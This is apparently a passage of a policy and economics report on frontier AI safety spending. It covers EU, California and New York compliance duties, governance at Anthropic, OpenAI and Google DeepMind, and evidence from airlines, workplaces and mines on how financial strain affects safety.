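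Laws in the European Union, California and New York require frontier developers to do some safety work whether their revenue rises or falls. The duties described here do not set a minimum amount of spending, but they create one indirectly because companies have to pay for the staff, tests and equipment they need to comply.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk," meaning risks from highly capable models that could affect the whole EU market or society. Developers have to evaluate these models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. According to Recital 114, developers should evaluate a model before first putting it on the market, and the evaluations should include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

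California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, places its fullest duties on "large frontier developers," which have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now uses the same thresholds and requires nearly the same safety documents, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

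| Duty | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test for dangerous abilities | Yes, including adversarial testing | As the company's own safety framework provides | As in California | Staff, computing, outside testers |
| Reduce the risks | Yes | Follow the company's own framework | As in California | Staff, safeguards |
| Protect the model | Adequate cybersecurity | Follow the company's own framework | As in California | Staff, equipment |
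| Report serious incidents | Without undue delay | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Staff, monitoring |
| Report risks from internal use | – | Usually every three months | Every three months | Staff |
| Pay for the regulator | – | – | A share of the oversight office's costs | Fee |
| Highest fine | €15 million or 3% of yearly worldwide revenue, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | – |

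The two state laws largely let companies set their own minimum for safety spending. A company has to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it tests for catastrophic risks, reduces them and secures its models. If it promises a month of testing before each release, it has to pay for that month. It can weaken the promise if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so the public can see a cut but the laws don't prevent it.

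The EU rules leave companies less choice. Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. The code requires companies to give the people who manage risks enough staff, money and computing power, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. This is closer to a rule about budgets than the state laws are, but companies can disagree about how much is enough. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, judged that the code's safety chapter sets a minimum far above what was then normal in the industry.

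The EU can fine frontier AI developers far more than US states can. It has had the power to fine them since August 2, 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The maximum for these companies is 3% of yearly revenue, which at third-quarter sales rates is about $2.0 billion for Anthropic, $1.2 billion for OpenAI and $15 billion for Alphabet. For Anthropic and OpenAI, that is about as large as high estimates of their yearly safety budgets. California's maximum for one violation is $1 million, or about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue.

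The EU's maximum fine shrinks with revenue. If lower prices cut Anthropic's revenue by 30%, the maximum would fall from $2.0 billion to $1.4 billion, while the cost of complying would stay about the same. Enforcement is also uncertain. The European Commission says it prefers to begin with technical discussions with companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out that California's law does not make clear what counts as violating a company's own framework. New York will not enforce its law until January 2027.

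Nobody has published a reliable estimate of what these duties cost a frontier developer. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US*, from the think tank the American Enterprise Institute, calls estimates of compliance costs "notoriously unreliable." Suppose the invented company needs $0.1 billion of its $0.5 billion safety budget to meet its legal duties. If losing half its gross profit cuts that budget to $0.39 billion, the amount left for other safety work falls from $0.40 billion to $0.29 billion. That is a 27% cut, compared with 21% for the whole budget. Long-term research would be cut more because the law requires testing and reporting.

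A legal minimum can also lower safety if it applies to the wrong companies. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a developer of a general-purpose AI system and the firms that adapt the system for particular uses. A weak minimum that applies only to those firms can make the final product less safe, because the developer leaves more of the safety work to them. The duties in the table avoid this problem because they fall on the developer. But the $500 million revenue threshold exempts smaller developers from most of the state duties, even if their cheap models compete with Claude or ChatGPT. Anthropic's revenue in 2024 was below the threshold.

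### Who controls the companies

Shareholders who want higher profits could press a company to spend less on safety. Whether they succeed depends on who appoints the directors, since the directors can replace the chief executive and approve the budget.

At Anthropic, public shareholders have almost no control. According to Fortune's October 2026 article on the company's share structure, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock. Through a holding company they own together, the seven founders hold a single special share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. They keep this vote even if they give away their ordinary shares, but their control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

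These arrangements protect the trustees' and founders' choices, so Anthropic can give safety a larger share than investors would like, but it is not required to. The trust's powers have no end date, but the company can amend them. Unhappy investors can still sell their shares, which would make staff pay and new capital more expensive.

Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, a choice that shareholders might have opposed. Pretraining is the longest and most expensive stage of building a model. Dario Amodei announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on November 30, 2026, 11 days after the company's shares began trading. He said that no incident had prompted it and that smaller-scale research would continue.

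Safety budgets don't include the cost of such a delay, which could exceed the cost of a company's entire safety staff. Anthropic took in about $1.3 billion a week in the third quarter. If its next model would raise revenue by 10% and arrives six weeks late, the company loses about $0.8 billion in sales. At a gross margin of 50% to 75%, that is $0.4 billion to $0.6 billion of gross profit, compared with an estimated safety budget of $0.23 billion to $1.20 billion for all of 2025. The cost could be lower because Anthropic can use the chips for other work while it waits, or higher if a rival wins customers.

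Falling prices can reduce the revenue a company loses with each week of delay, because the new model may earn less. But if rivals quickly match every new model, a company that releases six weeks late may lose much of the short period in which it can charge high prices.

The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints and can remove the directors of OpenAI's business. The company agreed to this structure with the attorneys general of Delaware and California in October 2025. On questions of safety and security, directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can require further safeguards and stop the release of a model. These powers let the Foundation block a risky decision, but do not set a safety budget. Nearly the same people sat on both boards at the time of the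 agreement, which made the Foundation less likely to overrule the business.

OpenAI's directors have found that their legal control has limits. On November 17, 2023, the nonprofit's board removed Altman as chief executive, saying it had lost confidence in his ability to lead. Staff had raised concerns about his handling of safety and commercialization, among other matters. After the removal, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, investors pressed for his return, and he was back within five days. A law firm that later reviewed the episode for OpenAI concluded that the board removed him because of a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about product safety or the company's finances.

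Money may have influenced the outcome even though OpenAI was not short of it. Employees were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and they risked losing that chance if the company collapsed. Many also supported Altman for other reasons. A board that wants to give safety a much larger share of the budget at the expense of growth would have to consider whether staff paid largely in equity would stay.

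Google DeepMind has less independence than either company. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a majority of the votes at Alphabet through special shares. The Wall Street Journal reported that DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, but Google ended the talks in 2021. Alphabet can easily afford to protect DeepMind's safety budget, but its managers decide whether to do so.

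### Financial strain and safety in other industries

Older industries have much better data on whether safety suffers when companies earn less. Researchers usually measure accidents, because few companies track what they spend on safety.

*Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) compared the operating margin (operating profit as a percentage of revenue) of 35 large US passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986 with their accidents in the following year. It adjusted for flight length, experience, foreign and Alaskan routes, and changes over time. An operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents, or 3.17 instead of 3.42 per million departures.

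For all airlines together, the 95% confidence interval narrowly includes no effect. The link was stronger when Rose compared each airline with its own record in other years, which makes it less likely that skilled managers were the cause of both high profits and few accidents. Among small airlines, the same rise in margin went with about 15% to 21% fewer accidents, while large airlines showed no clear effect. Rose suggests this may be because large airlines can raise money more easily or because regulators watch them more closely.

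A later study by Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University examined 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that they were safest when their financial results were much better or much worse than in the recent past, according to BYU. For every 10% by which an airline missed or exceeded its profit goal, its chance of an accident was 7% lower. Managers close to a target may cut safety to reach it, while those far from it have little to gain by doing so. Anthropic now has public shareholders who will compare its results with forecasts every quarter, so it may face this temptation even when it has plenty of money.

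*Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) used injury records from 25,380 US workplaces belonging to 2,251 companies between 2002 and 2009. When a company's debt rose by 22% of its assets, a typical variation in the sample, injuries the next year were 5.6% higher than average, and injuries that kept people off work were 6.5% higher. Cash holdings and cash flow had no such link to injuries when the study compared each workplace with itself over time.

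Debt and injuries could rise together for other reasons, such as bad management. Cohn and Wardlaw therefore looked at three events that changed companies' cash for reasons unrelated to safety:

- In 2004 the US government let companies bring foreign profits home at a much lower tax rate, which gave some of them extra cash.
- In the 2007–2008 financial crisis, companies whose debts happened to fall due had trouble replacing them.
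- When oil prices changed, oil producers had more or less cash to spend on their other businesses.

The results broadly agree and imply that a typical increase in cash flow lowers injuries by about 8% to 12%. The oil comparison is the weakest because it covers only 150 workplaces owned by 19 oil producers. Cohn and Wardlaw also cite an earlier, smaller study in which inspectors found fewer safety violations at companies with more debt, though that study didn't count injuries.

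Hospitals show a similar pattern on some measures. Studies reviewed in *Performing well in financial management and quality of care* link falling profits to worse patient safety in nursing and surgery, but not to higher death rates.

Like workplace safety, safety research at an AI company competes for money with more profitable projects, and its benefits arrive slowly and are hard to measure. Cohn and Wardlaw argue that these traits make safety spending especially easy to cut. The difference between small and large airlines also applies to AI companies, since Alphabet can absorb a bad year more easily than OpenAI can.

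Profit margins are a poor measure of strain at AI companies, however. OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 was 109% of its revenue, before counting pay in shares. In part of Rose's data, the average airline margin was between −1% and 2%. An airline with losses like OpenAI's would have had to close, but OpenAI can still raise tens of billions of dollars. Its safety budget is more likely to be strained when investors stop supplying money than when its margin falls.

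AI companies may also lack some of the strong reasons airlines have to avoid accidents. Passengers can choose another airline, insurers can charge more, and regulators enforce detailed standards. A disaster caused by AI might mostly harm people who never bought the product. Safety cuts may also take longer to affect an AI company. If an airline skips maintenance, its planes become more dangerous within months, while an AI company that drops a research project may not need the results until it builds a much more capable model.

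*Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2025), the study most relevant to falling prices, combined about three decades of world prices for 16 metals with injury records from US mines. A single mine has little influence on these prices, so its safety record cannot have caused them to change. When the price of a mine's metal rose by 1%, injuries and illnesses per full-time worker rose by 0.15% and safety violations by 0.13%. Higher prices gave mines more money for safety, but also raised the value of the output lost during each hour of training or repairs.

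Charles and colleagues separated the two effects by studying companies that owned mines producing different metals. When the price rose for a metal that only one of a company's mines produced, the company had more cash, but an hour of lost output at its other mines cost no more than before. Injuries at those other mines then fell. More money therefore improved safety when it did not come with a stronger reason to produce.

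For an AI company, an extra dollar from investors resembles cash from a sister mine because, unlike higher API prices, it does not make chips more valuable for serving customers. If investors replace the income lost to falling API prices, the mining results suggest that the share that goes to safety could even rise.

The comparison with mines fails when lower prices increase usage. When metal prices fall, a mine tends to cut its workers' hours, which leaves more time for safety. But an AI company that cuts its prices may run short of chips, as OpenAI did in 2023.
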